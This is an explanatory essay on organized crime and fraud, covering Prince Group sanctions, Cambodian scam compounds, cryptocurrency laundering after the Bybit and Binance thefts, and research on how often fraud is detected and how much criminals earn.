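The US Treasury sanctioned 146 people and companies on the same day, which froze any property they had in America, and Britain imposed sanctions too. Taiwan then detained 25 people and seized assets linked to the group worth about $147 million, and Singapore seized more than S$150 million, as AML Intelligence reported. These governments could act because Chen had spread his wealth abroad, where Cambodian officials couldn't protect it.

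Chen remained free in Cambodia for almost three more months, until Cambodia handed him over to China on 7 January 2026. Cambodia also took away his titles and citizenship. *China charges alleged scam kingpin Chen Zhi with intentional injury* (Zhang, 2026) cites a report in the Chinese magazine *Caixin* that the authorities had formally arrested him on 6 July. Prosecutors had dropped a charge of concealing criminal proceeds and added charges of copyright infringement and intentional injury. Intentional injury can carry the death penalty if the victim dies, or if the attacker uses especially cruel means to cause severe injury.

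In October 2026 Cambodian officials said courts there had frozen more than $300 million in bank accounts linked to the case, along with casinos, buildings and other property worth nearly $1 billion. According to The Straits Times' *Anti-scam action sees US$1b in Cambodia’s Prince Group assets frozen*, they had found 198 companies connected with the group, about half of them overseas. The freezes are temporary, and judges have yet to decide whether the state can keep anything.

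The US Treasury sanctioned four more people and 41 companies on 5 November. Greig (2026), in *US issues more sanctions against Prince Group scam center affiliates*, quotes the Treasury's statement that senior executives had relied on "layers of offshore holding companies" and nominee directors, who lend their names to companies that other people run. Treasury officials said people in Prince Group had been moving money to relatives and assistants to escape the earlier sanctions. One executive had transferred properties in Japan and Cambodia to his wife and another man before the Treasury sanctioned him.

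Greig also reported that Chen's whereabouts and the state of the Chinese case were unknown. A public trial in Brooklyn might have produced evidence about the officials he allegedly paid, which a closed case in China is less likely to do.

### What ended the protection?

Chen was safe until the Cambodian government gave him up, which Greig attributes to pressure from the United States, China and Thailand. Neither the American charges nor the loss of the bitcoin was enough on its own to remove him. His guards could control workers inside a compound but could not hold off a state, and he had no equivalent of the gunmen Escobar used against Colombia.

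Something similar happened earlier in Kokang, a region of Myanmar on the Chinese border, where a few powerful families ran both the scam centres and the local militia with the backing of Myanmar's army. China lost patience in 2023. That October, rebel groups that promised to wipe out the scams attacked the region, apparently without Chinese objection, and took it within three months. Myanmar handed members of the families over to China, where courts convicted them of crimes including fraud and murder. In early 2026, China executed 11 people from the Ming family's gang and four from the Bai family's.

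The militias near Thailand have been harder to dislodge. In February 2025 Thailand cut off electricity, fuel and internet to several border towns after gangs there abducted a Chinese actor, and the militias released about 7,000 workers. That October Myanmar's army raided KK Park, one of the most notorious compounds. In November Thailand extradited She Zhijiang, the businessman behind Shwe Kokko, to China. But the militias kept their guns and territory. In late 2026 Jason Tower of the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, a research group, told AFP that Three Pagodas Pass, farther south along the border, had become a "major expansion area" for compounds.

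### Has Cambodia closed its compounds?

Chhay Sinarith, the minister in charge of Cambodia's campaign against scams, said in August 2026 that the country had eradicated large compounds. By his figures, the authorities investigated 910 sites between July 2025 and September 2026, including all 86 that they considered major. They charged and detained 5,778 people and sent home 22,892 foreigners from 40 countries.

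These numbers suggest a serious campaign, but the government is reporting on its own work. Cambodia has not published a full list of the sites it raided, so outsiders can't easily check whether they are still closed. The number of foreigners it sent home is less than a quarter of the UN's rough estimate of 100,000 workers. Many others fled on their own when the guards left, and some crowded into embassies asking for help, so the rest are not necessarily still at work.

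John Wojcik, an analyst at the cryptocurrency-tracing company TRM Labs, disputes the minister's claim. He told Reuters that many large compounds remain active and that other operators have split up into smaller sites, according to The Straits Times' *Cambodia to target scam ‘masterminds’ as critics question crackdown’s effectiveness*. He also said that the industry's technology, payment systems and money launderers still operated on a large scale. His company sells its services to governments and banks that fight such crime, so it has some interest in the threat continuing, but the continued sanctions against active networks support his account. Other analysts say that the politicians who protected the industry have escaped. The United States sanctioned one Cambodian senator, Kok An, in April 2026, though sanctions are not a conviction.

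A gang with 30 workers in a rented villa attracts less attention than one with 3,000 in a walled compound, but it has to pay for its own guards and find its own launderers, and neighbours might hear its prisoners. A gang that moves abroad has to find new protectors. American prosecutors say that Chui Kok Wa, a Malaysian, fled the Cambodian crackdown and started again in Madagascar in the summer of 2026. Investigators found shift rosters, bonus plans and instructions for manipulating victims' emotions on his phones, according to The Tribune's *US targets offshore network behind alleged scams*. He had apparently brought the whole method with him, but the authorities raided his compound within months.

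## Why is stolen money hard to use?

The scam gangs of Southeast Asia take much of their victims' money in cryptocurrency, and drug dealers collect cash. They can use either to pay a guard or a restaurant bill, but they can't easily buy a house with it, because the buyer's bank and the seller's lawyer usually have to ask where the money came from.

Tax offices and courts may also ask where the money came from. In 1931 prosecutors showed a jury how lavishly the Chicago gangster Al Capone had lived in years when he filed no tax returns, and he went to prison for tax evasion. In 2018 a London court ordered Zamira Hajiyeva, the wife of a jailed Azerbaijani banker, to explain how she had paid for a house near Harrods, the department store where she had spent more than £16 million in ten years.

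Money laundering means hiding the origin of illegal money so that its owner can spend or invest it openly. Someone who steals $20,000 hardly needs it, since he can spend the money on groceries over a year or two. Managers who take stolen money as salary and bonuses don't need it much either. Laundering matters most to outsiders who have stolen a lot.

### Placement, layering and integration

Textbooks divide laundering into three stages. **Placement** gets the money into the financial system. A million dollars in $20 notes weighs about 50 kilograms, so a drug dealer might mix his cash with the takings of a car wash. **Layering** moves the money through a series of accounts, companies and countries, so that an investigator has to obtain records from each. **Integration** brings it back with an innocent explanation, such as a loan from a company the criminal secretly owns.

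The scheme fits the cash trade in drugs better than it fits fraud. A fraud victim usually pays by bank transfer or cryptocurrency, so there is no cash to place, but the payment leaves a record and the fraudster has to move the money before the victim complains. Laundering can also mean paying tax. If the car wash is an American company and reports an extra $300,000 of drug money as profit, it owes $63,000 of federal tax on it.

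### The checks

Banks must identify their customers and find out who really owns the companies that open accounts. Criminals get around these checks by using other people's names, as Joseph O'Connor did after the Twitter takeover.

A bank that sees a payment it can't explain must send the authorities a suspicious-activity report, without telling the customer. American financial firms filed about 4.6 million of these in the year to September 2023. In a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large banks, the authorities followed up on only about 4 percent of the reports from a typical bank. The rest may still be useful, because investigators can search them years later, once they have a name to look for.

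Sanctions require less judgement from banks. A government publishes a list of people and companies whose property its banks must freeze without waiting for a trial. The obvious way to avoid this is to put property in the name of someone who isn't on the list.

Bitcoin and most other cryptocurrencies record every transfer on a blockchain, a ledger that anyone can read. The ledger lists addresses instead of names, but analysts can often work out which addresses belong to one owner and follow stolen money until it reaches an exchange, which should know who its customers are.

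### Where did Bybit's money go?

On 21 February 2025, staff at Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai, approved what looked like a routine transfer. Hackers had tampered with the software that displayed it, and the approval gave them control of a wallet holding about $1.5 billion, mostly in ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain.

Investigators attributed the Bybit theft to North Korea within days. An independent investigator known as ZachXBT showed that the thieves had combined some of the money with the proceeds of an earlier theft linked to North Korea. According to Crowdfund Insider's *North Korea’s Crypto Theft Machine Shows No Signs of Slowing* (2026), the tracing company Elliptic was among the first to blame North Korean state hackers. The FBI also blamed them on 26 February, in *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025). Anyone can check the shared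 addresses on the ledger, but outsiders can't check any intelligence the FBI also had.

By then the thieves were turning the ether into bitcoin and other currencies and scattering it across thousands of addresses. Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said on 20 March that they had converted 86 percent of it to bitcoin, according to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*. An Ethereum account keeps a running balance, but bitcoin is held in separate amounts, like banknotes, which an investigator has to trace one by one. The thieves also used mixers. The law firm Paul Hastings' *The Bybit Hack of 2025* explains that these services may pool many customers' coins and pay them out to new addresses in different amounts.

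Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, reported on 20 March 2025 that about 89 percent of the money stolen from the exchange was still traceable and 8 percent had "gone dark". A month later, 69 percent was traceable and 28 percent had gone dark. The Defiant's *Over 60% of Assets Stolen in Bybit’s $1.5 Billion Hack* cites another count, from Bybit's website, in which more than 60 percent was lost, or over $868 million.

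Money that has gone "dark" may not have reached Pyongyang. Global Ledger (2026), another tracing company, stops counting when funds enter an exchange or a mixer, because following them further is too unreliable. Even money that can be traced is often not recovered. In August 2026, almost 18 months after the theft, Bybit (2026) said it had recovered about $48.4 million and that exchanges and custodians had frozen about $30.5 million more, which together is about 5 percent of the total. German and Swiss authorities had also shut down two services that the thieves allegedly used, eXch and Cryptomixer.

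Investigators could watch the bitcoin from the Bybit theft move, but no company runs bitcoin, so nobody could cancel a transfer. On 29 October 2026 hackers took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the largest exchange, and the FBI blamed the same North Korean group. Some of this money could be frozen because it was in stablecoins, tokens whose issuer promises to keep their price at, say, one dollar. *Binance claws back first slice of $6.3 billion it lost* (Jeong) explains that the issuer can freeze or move these tokens without the holder's consent. *It's always North Korea* (White, 2026) reports that issuers froze about $2.4 billion of the stolen money. Within about a day, they had stopped some 30 times as much as Bybit had recovered or frozen in a year and a half.

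Getting the money back has taken Binance longer. About $825 million of the frozen tokens fall under both an Abu Dhabi court order and an American forfeiture suit, and the American orders take precedence if the two conflict, according to VOA's *Abu Dhabi court gives US orders priority*. By December, Binance had recovered only $27.8 million.

### Laundering for a fee

North Korea's hackers get help with some of this. In an earlier case, according to the Justice Department's *United States Files Complaint to Forfeit 280 Cryptocurrency Accounts*, they laundered the proceeds of two thefts through Chinese over-the-counter traders, who buy and sell cryptocurrency directly with customers.

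Professional launderers usually charge a share of the sum. In the 1990s American officials said the commission on drug money had risen from about 6 percent to as much as 20 percent, and credited their own controls. More recently, American investigators have described Chinese brokers who charge drug cartels only 1 or 2 percent. They can charge so little because they are also paid by rich people who want to move money out of China, which normally lets its citizens change only $50,000 a year into foreign currency. A broker can give these customers a cartel's dollars in America and take their yuan in China, so no money has to cross the border.

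Similar networks now handle cryptocurrency. Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) reports an estimate by the tracing company Chainalysis that criminals laundered more than $82 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, including $16.1 billion through Chinese-language networks. Other services specialise in a type of client. AudiA6, which served ransomware gangs, had processed about 10,333 bitcoin since 2021 when police dismantled it in 2026, according to NewsBTC's *Crypto Laundering Network Linked To Ransomware Gangs Dismantled By Law Enforcement* (2026).

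Criminals who move stolen money by bank transfer need money mules, people who pass the money through their own accounts, knowingly or not. Some mules think they have found an easy job processing payments from home. Mules help the organisers because bank records lead the police to the mules first, and the mules can say little about who recruited them. In one operation in 2023, Europol and its partners identified 10,759 mules and only 474 recruiters.

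### Huione

Launderers and scammers have to trust one another with large sums, and Huione Group, which handled much of the scam compounds' money, built a business on that need. It already ran a popular payment service, and in 2021 it launched Huione Guarantee, an online marketplace that acted as an intermediary and guaranteed deals between buyers and sellers, as Gambetta's third man did for the butcher and the cattle breeder. VietNamNet's *Trung Quốc áp giải ‘cánh tay phải’ của trùm lừa đảo* reports that merchants there openly sold laundering services, fake investment websites, personal data and face-swapping software.

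Estimates of Huione's size depend on what they count. The US Treasury's financial crimes office, FinCEN, alleged that Huione laundered at least $4 billion of illegal money between August 2021 and January 2025. Elliptic found that wallets used by Huione's marketplace and its merchants had handled at least $24 billion. When the FBI acted against Huione in June 2026, Elliptic (2026) put the figure for the marketplace and the laundering business at $134 billion. Elliptic's figures measure turnover, which can count the same dollar several times as it moves between merchants, so they overstate what criminals earned.

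FinCEN proposed cutting Huione off from the American financial system in May 2025 and did so in October. FinCEN's *Imposition of Special Measure Regarding Huione Group as a Foreign Financial Institution* (2025) bars American banks from keeping correspondent accounts for Huione, the accounts foreign institutions use to make payments in dollars. Banks must also watch for Huione's money arriving through other foreign banks. In December Huione said it was suspending its Cambodian branches. In April 2026 Cambodia sent Li Xiong, a former chairman of its payment company, to China, according to Reuters' *Cambodia says it extradited accused money laundering leader to China*. Chinese state television called him a core member of Chen Zhi's syndicate, which Prince Group denies.

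The trade has continued without Huione. In June 2026 FinCEN proposed extending the ban to H-Pay, which it considers a successor to Huione. *US disrupts Xinbi Guarantee marketplace fueling the cyber scam economy* (Reddick, 2026) reports that in September the United States sanctioned Xinbi Guarantee, a similar marketplace that had processed at least $24 billion. Officials seized $52.8 million from its wallets, about 0.2 percent of the amount it had processed.

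Ordinary exchanges also let the money in. Reporters at ICIJ, an international consortium of investigative journalists, traced more than $408 million that moved from Huione to customers' accounts at Binance between July 2024 and July 2025. At the time, two court-appointed monitors were overseeing Binance, which had pleaded guilty in 2023 to breaking American money-laundering law and agreed to pay $4.3 billion. At least $226 million more went to customers of another exchange, OKX.

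### Do the controls work?

The best-known evidence that anti-money-laundering rules stop little criminal money is a 2011 report by the UN Office on Drugs and Crime. It estimated that criminals laundered about $1.6 trillion in 2009, and that governments seized or froze less than 1 percent of the criminal money that went through the financial system, probably about 0.2 percent. In 2020 the researcher Ronald Pol called the rules perhaps the world's least effective policy experiment. He estimated that governments use them to recover less than 0.1 percent of criminal money, and that complying with them costs more than a hundred times the amount recovered.

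Pol's comparison weakens the case for the rules even if his figures are several times too pessimistic. But he counts only recovered money as a benefit. The rules may also discourage some crimes and help police find people, and nobody has measured either effect well. All these percentages depend on the total amount of criminal money, which is a guess.

Later estimates are higher. Europol calculated in 2016 that EU countries had frozen 2.2 percent of criminal proceeds between 2010 and 2014 and finally confiscated 1.1 percent. ChainCatcher reports a calculation by Binance's research arm that authorities and companies seized or froze about 11 percent of illegal cryptocurrency funds in 2025. CryptoRank explains that this is a share of the illegal funds investigators had identified, so it leaves out undetected crimes. Binance also has an interest in making cryptocurrency look clean. ICIJ's *Tracing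 firms say Binance’s clean-up claims left out key crime stats* describes an earlier case in which Binance claimed less exposure to crime than its rivals, citing data from a company that then said it had made no such comparison.

A single case can also distort these rates. The Prince Group bitcoin held by the American government was worth about $15 billion, equal to 18 percent of all the cryptocurrency laundering that Chainalysis counted for 2025. The IRS's *D.C. Scam Center Strike Force seizures of cryptocurrency* (2026) reports that the strike force had frozen or seized more than $580 million by February 2026, compared with American losses of nearly $10 billion a year.

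Defenders of anti-money-laundering controls point to the fees and delays that criminals face. Ilya Lichtenstein stole about 119,750 bitcoin from the exchange Bitfinex in 2016. More than five years later he had laundered only about a fifth of it and had no safe way to spend most of the rest. In 2022 agents seized most of what remained, by then worth $3.6 billion. Fees are weaker evidence, because the price of laundering should have risen if the controls were making it much harder, yet Chinese brokers undercut everyone else.

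The table gives a rough estimate of how much of a stolen dollar reaches the thief. It subtracts fees of 2 to 20 percent, the range American officials have described, from what remains after seizures and freezes.

| Case | Seized or frozen | Left after fees |
|---|---|---|
| UN estimate, upper limit | 1% | 79 to 97 cents |
| Bybit theft, 2025 | 5% | 76 to 93 cents |
| Binance Research, cryptocurrency in 2025 | 11% | 71 to 87 cents |
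| Binance theft, 2026 | 38% | 50 to 61 cents |

So a thief who stays free probably keeps between 70 and 97 cents of each dollar, and perhaps only half if he steals something that its issuer can freeze. North Korea may do worse than the Bybit row suggests, since outsiders don't know what its launderers charge, and the Wilson Center expected its government to receive "far below" $1.5 billion. The estimates also leave out bribes and accomplices' shares. Even the lowest estimate is a larger share of the value than thieves usually get for stolen goods.

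## Why are large frauds exposed, and how many never are?

A thief who stays free can keep most of what he steals, so the profit in fraud depends heavily on how often somebody finds out. On their own, court records and police figures can't show how often that happens, because they leave out crimes that nobody noticed. Researchers have studied who exposes frauds and have tried to estimate how many nobody discovers.

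### Who exposes fraud in large companies?

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at American companies with more than $750 million in assets between 1996 and 2004. The researchers started from a list of shareholder lawsuits, because lawyers sue almost automatically when bad news lowers a big company's share price. They dropped suits that a judge had dismissed or that had settled for less than $3 million. For each remaining case, they searched news coverage, about 800 articles on average, to work out who had first exposed the fraud. They credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* with exposing Enron, rather than Sherron Watkins, the executive whom the press called the Enron whistleblower.

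Among frauds that the company itself did not reveal, no group exposed more than a fifth. Employees exposed 17 percent, journalists 13 percent, and industry regulators, such as those who oversee health care, another 13 percent. Auditors exposed 10 percent, the SEC 7 percent and shareholders only 3 percent.

Dyck and colleagues think employees are good at exposing fraud because they come across the evidence in their ordinary work, while outsiders have to look for it. But employees have little reason to speak up. Among those who gave their names, 82 percent said the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties. Auditors who exposed a fraud were more likely to lose the client than those who kept quiet.

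Financial rewards seem to help expose fraud. American law lets people who report fraud against the government collect between 15 and 30 percent of what it recovers, and such frauds are most common in health care. Employees exposed 41 percent of the health-care frauds, compared with 14 percent in other industries. The successful claimants in the sample received an average of $46.7 million each. Auditing rules matter too. After a new standard in October 2002 made auditors more responsible for finding fraud, their share of discoveries rose from 6 to 24 percent, though the scandals at Enron and WorldCom had also given them reason to be careful.

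Most frauds are much smaller than these. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 cases worldwide in which people cheated the organisations they worked for. Tips exposed 43 percent of them, nearly three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method. More than half the tips came from employees, and almost a third came from customers and suppliers. Outside auditors found only around 3 percent of the frauds.

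The median fraud in the ACFE survey lasted 12 months and cost $104,000. For owners and executives the medians were 23 months and $475,000, and for ordinary employees they were eight months and $50,000. Organisations with a formal way to report suspicions, such as a hotline, caught frauds after 11 months, compared with 17 months at those without one, though they may also be better run. All these figures cover only frauds that somebody caught and investigated, so they leave out frauds that were never discovered, however long those lasted.

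### The arithmetic of secrecy

Because so many frauds come out through tips, a fraud should be harder to hide the more people know about it. Suppose that each insider has a chance p of exposing the scheme in any year, and that the insiders act independently. One insider stays quiet for a year with probability 1 − p. If n insiders must all stay quiet for t years, the scheme survives with probability

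(1 − p)^(nt)

The table uses a p of 2 percent, which is an invented figure.

| Insiders | Survives one year | Survives ten years | Even chance of exposure after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 82% | 34 years |
| 3 | 94% | 55% | 11 years |
| 10 | 82% | 13% | 3.4 years |
| 100 | 13% | about 1 in 600 million | 4 months |

People and years count equally here, so ten insiders over ten years carry the same risk of exposure as a hundred over one year. A fraudster who halves the number of insiders can expect the fraud to last twice as long.

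Real cases don't always follow the formula. According to ACFE, frauds by one person, two people and three or more all lasted a median of 12 months, although the largest groups took almost six times as much as a lone thief. One reason may be that accomplices help hide the theft. If the clerk who orders the goods and the manager who approves the bill are both stealing, neither will check the other. The number of thieves also leaves out honest colleagues and customers, who can send tips too.

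The formula also assumes that every group is equally discreet. Suppose instead that the insiders in half of all ten-person schemes would never talk, while each insider in the other half has a 4 percent chance of talking each year. The average chance is still 2 percent, but about 51 percent of the schemes now last ten years, instead of 13 percent, because the discreet groups all survive undetected.

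A tip also has to convince someone. Markopolos wrote to the SEC about Madoff for years. If only one tip in five leads to an investigation that finds the fraud, the 2 percent in the table falls to 0.4 percent, and a fraud with ten insiders has a 67 percent chance of lasting ten years. But a fraud can also collapse without anyone talking. By the table's estimates, a lone operator would probably last for decades, but the typical Ponzi scheme in the SEC's cases, usually run by one person, lasted about three years.

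### Can thousands of people keep a secret?

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, used a similar formula to argue that large conspiracies, such as a faked Moon landing, would soon come to light. In his model, the chance that a secret has come out after t years is

1 − e^(−φt), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

N is the number of conspirators, and φ is roughly the chance that at least one of them talks in a given year. If each has a 2 percent chance of talking in a given year, a conspiracy of three has a 56 percent chance of lasting ten years and a conspiracy of ten has a 16 percent chance, close to the figures in the table.

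David Grimes estimated p from three secrets that had been exposed: the mass surveillance by America's National Security Agency that Edward Snowden revealed, misleading forensic work at the FBI's laboratory, and the Tuskegee study, in which health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated. He concluded that conspiracies of a thousand people or more quickly become untenable.

Readers criticised Grimes's mathematics within days. nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, an online comment, pointed out that some of his curves showed the chance of exposure falling over time, although a secret that has come out cannot become secret again. Another reader objected that the three cases gave very different leak rates, about five in a million per person per year in two of them and about 50 times as high in the third. The editor replied that Grimes had used the lowest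 rate, which favours the conspirators. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, fixed the equations and kept his conclusions, because the error affected only shrinking groups and his conclusions had assumed a constant number of conspirators.

Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, raises two objections that the correction doesn't resolve. The first is that Grimes estimated his leak rate only from exposed conspiracies. Nobody can add the successful ones, because nobody knows what they are. This makes conspirators look more likely to leak than they are, although choosing the lowest of the three rates should offset some of the error.

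The second objection is that the result depends almost entirely on how many people know the secret, which outsiders have to guess. Grimes counted all 411,000 people who worked for NASA in 1965 as members of the supposed Moon conspiracy. Hagen, who is not arguing that anyone faked the landing, thinks a few hundred might have been enough. At five leaks per million people a year, a secret shared by 411,000 people would probably come out within a year, while one shared by 300 would have a 93 percent chance of lasting 50 years.

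Hagen also notes that Snowden and the men who exposed the other two scandals worked for the institution and found out about the wrongdoing, but had not planned it. That fits the ACFE figures better than it fits the idea of a conspirator who breaks down and confesses.

### What Arthur Andersen's collapse revealed

To estimate how many frauds go undetected, researchers need a period when scrutiny suddenly increased, such as the one after Enron collapsed. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, also audited about a fifth of America's large listed companies, and they all had to find new auditors. The new firms did not want to inherit the next scandal, and journalists and short sellers were looking for it.

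In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) used this to estimate, in five steps, what share of frauds people normally catch.

1. They compared 353 large companies that Andersen had audited in 2001 with 2,404 that other firms had audited.
2. They counted frauds that began before 30 November 2001 and came out by the end of 2003. Nobody had expected Andersen to collapse, so fear of the extra scrutiny could not have prevented these frauds.
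3. They assumed that fraud had been equally common in both groups.
4. They assumed that the extra scrutiny had exposed every fraud at Andersen's former clients.
5. They divided the rate of exposed fraud at the other companies by the rate at Andersen's former clients.

If 3 percent of Andersen's former clients turned out to be committing fraud, compared with 1 percent of other companies, then ordinary scrutiny must have missed two frauds in three. Dyck and colleagues made this comparison for four kinds of misconduct. The table gives the number of cases, calculated from their published totals and ratios.

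| Type of case | Andersen's former clients | Other companies | Share normally caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud that an auditor helped to expose | 7 (2.0%) | 14 (0.6%) | 29% |
| Accounts corrected for more than clerical errors | 51 (14.4%) | 117 (4.9%) | 34% |
| Shareholder lawsuits for securities fraud | 15 (4.2%) | 48 (2.0%) | 47% |
| SEC action over accounting | 13 (3.7%) | 46 (1.9%) | 52% |

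The researchers trust the first two rows most because new auditors are good at finding false accounts but unlikely to discover, say, that a company has fixed prices with a rival. Their best estimate, which combines those rows, is that people normally catch 33 percent of frauds, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 24 to 45 percent.

They then estimated how common fraud is. Between 1998 and 2005, an average of 3.4 percent of large companies were committing securities fraud that later came out. If that is a third of the total, about 10 percent of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year, with a range of 7 to 14 percent. Using the 47 percent from the lawsuits themselves would have given about 7 percent. These frauds are alleged, because the companies settled out of court and nobody proved that their managers had meant to deceive.

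### Which way could the estimate be wrong?

The fourth step almost certainly makes the hidden share look too small, because new auditors and journalists can't have found every fraud. If they exposed only three-quarters of the frauds at Andersen's former clients, the estimated share of frauds normally caught falls from 33 to about 25 percent. The scandals also made investors and regulators more suspicious of every company, which would have raised the detection rate at the others and hidden some of the difference between the two groups.

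The third step could err in the opposite direction. If Andersen's clients had committed one and a half times as much fraud as other companies, the normal detection rate would be about 50 percent. Dyck and colleagues compared the two groups on eight measures covering 1998 to 2000 and found that Andersen's clients were no more likely to be cheating than other companies. Leaving out the industries where Andersen had unusually many or few clients hardly changed the results.

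They also repeated the comparison for frauds that came to light between 2004 and 2006, when the extra attention should have faded. The ratio was close to one for SEC actions and corrected accounts, as expected if the two groups were alike. This also suggests that the earlier scrutiny had not merely brought forward discoveries that would have happened anyway, since the other companies did not catch up in later years. The ratio for shareholder lawsuits was 0.63, which could be chance with only 53 cases, but it gives weaker support than the other two measures.

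Two further weaknesses are harder to test. Nervous auditors may have told Andersen's former clients to correct borderline accounts that they would have accepted from other companies, and the study would count some of those corrections as hidden misconduct. The number of cases is also small, so finding five instead of seven among Andersen's former clients would change the first row of the table from 29 percent to 41 percent.

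The study covers large American listed companies around the turn of the century, so we can't apply its one-third estimate to bribery, drug trafficking or small frauds. But even if the discovery rate was 45 percent, the top of its range, more than half of the frauds at these companies went undiscovered, although auditors, analysts and regulators watch them more closely than almost any others.

### Victims who don't report

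When fraud targets ordinary people, the victim often knows about it but tells nobody, like most of the marks in Maurer's book. American consumers reported losing $12.5 billion to fraud in 2024. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which collects these reports, estimates that the true total could be as high as $195.9 billion, almost 16 times as much, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*.

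That figure is the top of a very wide range. People aged 60 and over reported losing $2.4 billion in 2024, but the FTC put their real losses at between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion, depending on the method, as Fox Business' *Older Americans lost up to $81.5B in the past year* reports. *Five Fraud Stats From 2025*, a post on a consumer website, omits "as high as" and says Americans lost an estimated $196 billion. It also says law enforcement agencies believe only 2 to 6.7 percent of victims report their losses.

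Estimates of total losses depend heavily on whether people who lose a lot report more often than people who lose a little. Older Americans who lost more than $100,000 accounted for about 68 percent of the $2.4 billion that older people reported losing. To use invented rates as an illustration, if victims report one dollar in 20 whatever the size of the loss, total losses are $48 billion. If they report half the money in the large losses and one dollar in 20 of the rest, the total is about $19 billion. Victims with large losses probably do report more often, so the method that gives the lower estimate deserves some weight.

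Other totals also depend on a multiplier. *The Scam Economy* (2026), a report by the advocacy group Consumer Federation of America, estimates that Americans lost at least $119 billion to online scams and crimes in 2024, about seven times what victims reported to the FBI. ACFE asked fraud investigators what share of revenue organisations lose to fraud, and their typical answer was 5 percent. Applying that to the world's economic output gives more than $5.5 trillion a year. But the 5 percent is the opinion of people whose job is to find fraud, and economic output isn't the same as revenue.

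### Do criminals nearly always fail?

Most famous criminals are famous because they were caught. Judging by them alone can make fraud and organized crime seem to fail nearly always, since most of the famous fraudsters and gangsters ended up in prison, bankrupt or dead. This is an example of survivorship bias, the error of judging a group by the members one happens to see. Usually the failures go unseen, as when people admire old buildings and forget the ones that fell down, but with crime it is the successes that go unseen.

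Many frauds in large companies are probably never exposed, if Dyck and colleagues are even roughly right. The same is probably true of consumer fraud, because most victims never report it. A fraud can also succeed even if it is later exposed. Hagen cites the philosopher David Coady's point that a conspiracy often needs to stay secret only until the conspirators have what they want. Gregor MacGregor, for example, died a free man long after the truth about Poyais came out.

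However, an undetected fraud doesn't necessarily make anyone rich. A manager who exaggerates sales in one bad year and stops when business improves may never be caught, but he may gain only his usual bonus. The belief that large frauds are eventually exposed holds up much better for Ponzi schemes, because they have to keep growing and their operators can't avoid exposure by keeping quiet.

We know less about how survivorship bias affects our view of criminals' skill. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 fraudsters are exceptionally able, and that the police catch 10 percent of these and 60 percent of the rest. Only ten of the 550 who are caught, or fewer than one in 50, are exceptionally able, compared with 90 of the 450 still free, or one in five. If real fraud is like this, we badly underestimate what skill can do when we judge it by the known cases.

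But the most capable people may mostly avoid crime. A brilliant accountant can get rich legally, without risking prison, and so has less to gain from stealing than someone with poor prospects. In that case, the fraudsters still at large would mainly be people who were lucky or stole too little for anyone to notice, and few would be masterminds. But even then, we couldn't learn from recorded frauds how much a brilliant person could steal if he tried.

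Famous cases are also misleading because journalists and historians prefer large frauds. Madoff, for instance, took more than a thousand times as much as the median Ponzi scheme in the SEC's cases. A reader who knows only the famous cases will overestimate how much a typical fraudster takes, and may also overestimate the chance of getting caught.

Davies's impression that most swindlers are unimpressive people could arise because the clever ones escaped detection or because they chose other careers. Telling these explanations apart would require a sample of people chosen without regard to whether they were caught, and a measure of their ability. The Andersen study comes closest to such a sample, but it counted companies and did not measure how clever their managers were.

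## How much wealth and power has crime brought, and does skill raise the return?

A few researchers have measured both the ability and the income of criminals, mostly people far less famous than Madoff, such as street dealers and members of the American Mafia.

### Pay in a drug gang

*An Economic Analysis of a Drug-Selling Gang's Finances* (2000), by the economist Steven Levitt and the sociologist Sudhir Venkatesh, analyses four years of detailed accounts kept by a Chicago gang that sold crack cocaine around 1990. One local leader, known as J. T., made about $100,000 a year. According to the Los Angeles Times (2005), his three officers earned about $7 an hour and his 50 or so foot soldiers, who sold the drugs, earned about $3.30, which was below the federal minimum wage. Many of the foot soldiers also had lawful jobs. Someone who stayed in the gang for all four years had about a one in four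 chance of being killed, or 7 percent a year, nearly twice the estimated risk for members of Mexican cartels.

Levitt and Venkatesh think members accepted these terms because they hoped to become leaders, but the odds were poor. If a leader lasted four years on average (a figure assumed for illustration), each of the 53 men below him had about a 1 in 210 chance of replacing him in any year. Each also had a 1 in 14 chance of dying that year.

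Dealers do better in some other places. Rodgers (2017), in *Why do drug dealers still live with their moms?*, compared Chicago with Managua, the capital of Nicaragua, where dealers earned much more than the median local wage. He attributes the difference partly to the local job market and partly to a less centralised drug trade, which presumably left bosses with a smaller share.

### Does competence pay?

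*When Crime Pays* (McCarthy and Hagan, 2001) draws on interviews from the summer of 1992 with 482 homeless young people in Toronto and Vancouver, 58 percent of whom had sold drugs since leaving home. Those who specialised in selling drugs, worked willingly with others and wanted to be rich earned more. Competence, defined as intellectual capacity, dependability and self-confidence, strengthened the effects of specialising and cooperating. According to UC Davis, where McCarthy taught, the drug sellers made about $101 a day, compared with $37 a day before tax for homeless youths in lawful jobs.

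This comparison makes crime look better than it is, because it leaves out prison, injury and addiction. It may also leave out people who sold drugs badly and gave up. Loughran, Nguyen and colleagues (2013), in *The Returns to Criminal Capital*, found that ignoring such selection badly distorts estimates of criminal wages. When they accounted for it in a study of serious adolescent offenders, illegal wages still rose with experience, though by less and less, and specialists still earned more. They also cite an experiment in which active burglars remembered more details from photographs of houses than other people did, so some criminal skill is real expertise.

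### What school was worth to the Mafia

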